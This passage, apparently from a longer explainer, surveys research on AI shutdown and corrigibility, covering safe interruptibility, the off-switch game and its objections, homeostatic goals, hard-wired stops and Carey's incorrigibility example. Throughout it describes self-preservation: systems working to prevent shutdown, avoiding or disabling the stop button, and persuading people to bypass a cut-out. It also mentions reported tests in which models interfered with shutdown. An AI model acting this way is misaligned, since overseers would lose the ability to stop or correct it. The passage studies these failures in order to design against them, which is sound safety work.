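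One solution treats a stop as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. During an interruption the robot follows a second set of instructions, such as "stand still", and the learning program records that it stood still. Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, use this record differently, though both estimate the value of entering the short route from what happens next, at the walkway, where continuing earns 10 and standing still earns 0.

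| Method | Action at the walkway that it counts | Value of the short route | Route it settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | 10 | Short |
| Sarsa | The one the robot actually took | 5 | Long |
| Modified Sarsa | One the robot's own rules would have chosen | 10 | Short |

These values leave out the random actions the methods occasionally take to explore. Q-learning is safely interruptible because the forced stop lowers only its estimate for standing still. Sarsa learns the value of what the robot actually does, including the stops, so it is safely interruptible only with the small change in the last row.

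The result depends on how the program records an interruption. If the supervisor cuts the power and the program records that the robot chose to continue and earned nothing, even Q-learning will average the value of continuing down to 5, and the robot will take the detour.

The proof for these two methods also requires strong assumptions. The robot's environment must have a finite number of states, and the robot must be able to reach every state from every other, which rules out permanent damage. It must also try every action in every state infinitely often. The guarantee applies only in the limit, so it does not cover the robot's behavior early in learning.

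The proof requires the stop button to fail at random, though less and less often over time, because if stops always worked, the robot might never explore what lies beyond them. On one of the permitted schedules, a press still has no effect about 7% of the time after a million steps. Each step is a separate chance, so holding the button for three steps would fail only about once in 2,600 attempts, and a designer can choose a schedule with fewer failures. Still, no machine standard would accept an emergency stop designed to fail some of the time. A separate hard-wired stop could handle real emergencies, but the proof would not cover its use.

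Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised learner that can handle any deterministic, computable environment. They left open whether some methods, such as *policy search*, can be adapted easily. Policy search methods adjust a controller's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and they include some used to train large language models.

A safely interruptible robot also doesn't prepare for a stop, because it learns to act as if none were coming. It might start carrying a heavy load a minute before a scheduled shutdown. The two researchers thought planned stops might need a completely different solution.

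### The off-switch game

A system that plans can work out the effect of being stopped even if it has never been stopped before. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a survival instinct, a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee may act against its off switch if it works out that the coffee will not arrive if somebody presses the switch.

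Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, says designers want a system that shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems suggesting that systems meeting some conditions that seem innocent will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

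Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the robot uncertain about what people want. In their game, the robot aims to do what is best for a person but does not know how much the person values a particular action. It has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

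If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible, because the person will block the action only if the result would be bad. The robot has a reason not to disable the switch because it can learn from a press about the goal it is supposed to serve.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example of Russell's in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user agrees 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

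Neth also raises the main objection, which is that people sometimes give the wrong answer. They may mishear, lie or misjudge what they want. Suppose that the assistant is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking without asking is worth 40, so the assistant should not ask if ε is above about 1.2%. The limit is much higher for the less confident assistant.

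| Assistant's estimate of the value | Book without asking | Ask a user who never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

People could easily err more than 1.2% of the time. HSE's typical figure for operators responding to alarms is one failure in ten, though that is a different task. The objection matters because the proposal was meant to make systems accept correction even when designers could not specify the goal exactly. As Neth points out, the designers now have to get the system's initial estimates right, which is presumably as hard as specifying the goal.

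Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that the robot's reason to wait weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the person less reliable. This is sometimes desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Making the robot extremely uncertain would strengthen its reason to wait but leave it of little use.

The system's reason to wait for people may also be temporary. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes another option for the system, which is to avoid shutdown, learn as much as it can about people's wishes by watching them, and then act alone. Once it has nothing more to learn, it has no reason to wait for anyone. If its starting assumptions were wrong, it may settle confidently on the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limit of their game, in which the person's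 decision is the robot's only source of information.

Private information can defeat the argument even when the person makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

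| Computer | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which code it is proposing to run. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. An assistant that serves its user perfectly will therefore sometimes act without asking.

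Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can safely leave every decision to the user if it can pass on everything it has observed. But they also found cases in which giving the assistant a limited way to communicate, or giving the user more information, made the assistant ask less often.

*Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions under which a system of this kind shuts down when it should. One is that people never request an unneeded shutdown, but ordinary safety practice can lead them to do so. A person should switch off the tank's heater even if the chance of overheating is only slightly above 1 in 10,000, so nearly all such stops could turn out to be unneeded. A system that learned from this record might give each new press little weight, just as operators come to ignore a cut-out that often trips falsely.

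### Goals that work like a setpoint

Another proposal is to change the system's goal. The essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should keep several quantities within target ranges, as living things do, instead of increasing one quantity without limit. The designer penalises deviations in either direction, typically by the square of their size, so a large error in one quantity outweighs small errors in several others. A system told to make 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop. According to the essay, such a system would also accept correction more readily, because it is designed for targets that may change and has no strong reason to prevent new ones.

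The first part of this argument is convincing. A system that has made its 100 paperclips gains little by taking over another factory, and if nothing can undo its work, it loses nothing by being shut down then.

The second part is weaker, because a feedback device acts against whatever disturbs the quantity it controls. If someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat heats the room more. It leaves its own switch alone only because it cannot predict what the switch will do. Suppose a planning system runs the tank, with a target of 60 °C and a penalty equal to the square of any deviation from it. The system predicts that the household will switch it off for eight hours. The water would cool to about 24 °C, and the penalty by morning would be about 1,300. If the system could keep the power on, the penalty would be zero. So even a bounded target gives the system a reason to prevent the shutdown.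 The same is true of the robot that fetches coffee, whose goal is bounded because one cup is enough.

Changing the target raises the same problem. If the system judges the future by its current target of 60 °C, a future at 50 °C carries a penalty of 100, which the system can avoid by keeping the household away from the dial. A designer could instead have the system judge each moment by the target set at that time. But the system might then lower its penalty by getting the household to choose an easy target, such as room temperature.

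The essay acknowledges part of this difficulty, listing the acceptance of changed targets as an open challenge and saying that the details still need to be worked out and tested in practice. It also suggests adding goals such as being agreeable and not harming the operators. These would help only if they outweighed the system's other goals. In the tank example, a penalty of 1,000 for interfering with the switch would be too small.

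### When a hard-wired stop is enough

A hard-wired stop cuts the power without going through the controller, so it works whatever command the controller is giving. This holds as long as the controller can't affect the stop, and how to ensure that depends on the type of controller.

| Controller | How stops can affect its behaviour | What the designer has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, does not plan | Only through its training | Training did not teach it to avoid stops |
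| Goes on learning | Through its record of past stops | The learning rule leaves stops out |
| Plans | Through its predictions, even before the first stop | None of its actions can weaken the stop |

A frozen controller that does not plan is close to a thermostat, because stopping it does not change its weights. But if the warehouse robot learned its detour before the developers froze it, it will keep taking it. They can check for this by comparing its routes with those of a robot that nobody stopped during training.

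A controller that keeps learning needs repeated checks, because its behaviour may drift after the first one. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted records can bias what the system learns, so even for a saw or a heater, it may not be enough to pause learning during each stop and discard the interrupted trial. The safest arrangement gives the controller no way to make a stop less likely to work.

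A system that plans may be able to affect its own override even after its weights are frozen, because a frozen network can still predict what will happen if somebody tries to switch it off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, reported that some advanced models had interfered with shutdown in its tests. Such tests show that a system can interfere with its own override, but they do not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

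*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a hard-wired stop helps only if the system cannot avoid it. A system that is uncertain about people's wishes has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward. Half of the faulty systems cause a loss of 50, which averages 2.5 over all systems. No system can gain more than 2, so the overall average is negative. Adding a shutdown instruction that the system may ignore does not help, because the same error removes its reason to obey. If the system has to obey, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But when Carey gave the system a way to avoid the state in which the button works, the faulty systems took it and the average became negative again.

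Rewarding the system for accepting shutdown did not reliably solve this problem. When the reward was large, even a correctly programmed system shut itself down and did no work. When the reward matched what the system would otherwise have earned, a trivial gain from avoiding the button was enough to make the system avoid it. Carey concluded that the stop should be a small, verified module that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The system should have no incentive to remove or damage the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

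Designers can meet the first of these requirements most easily by limiting what the system can do. If a planning system on the tank can only choose a heating rate between 0 and 1.2 °C a minute, no sequence of choices will hold the cut-out's contacts closed. If it can also send messages to the household, it could persuade somebody to ignore an alarm or leave the wall switch on. The 80 °C cut-out would still open without anyone acting, but the system could also persuade somebody to bypass it with a wire.
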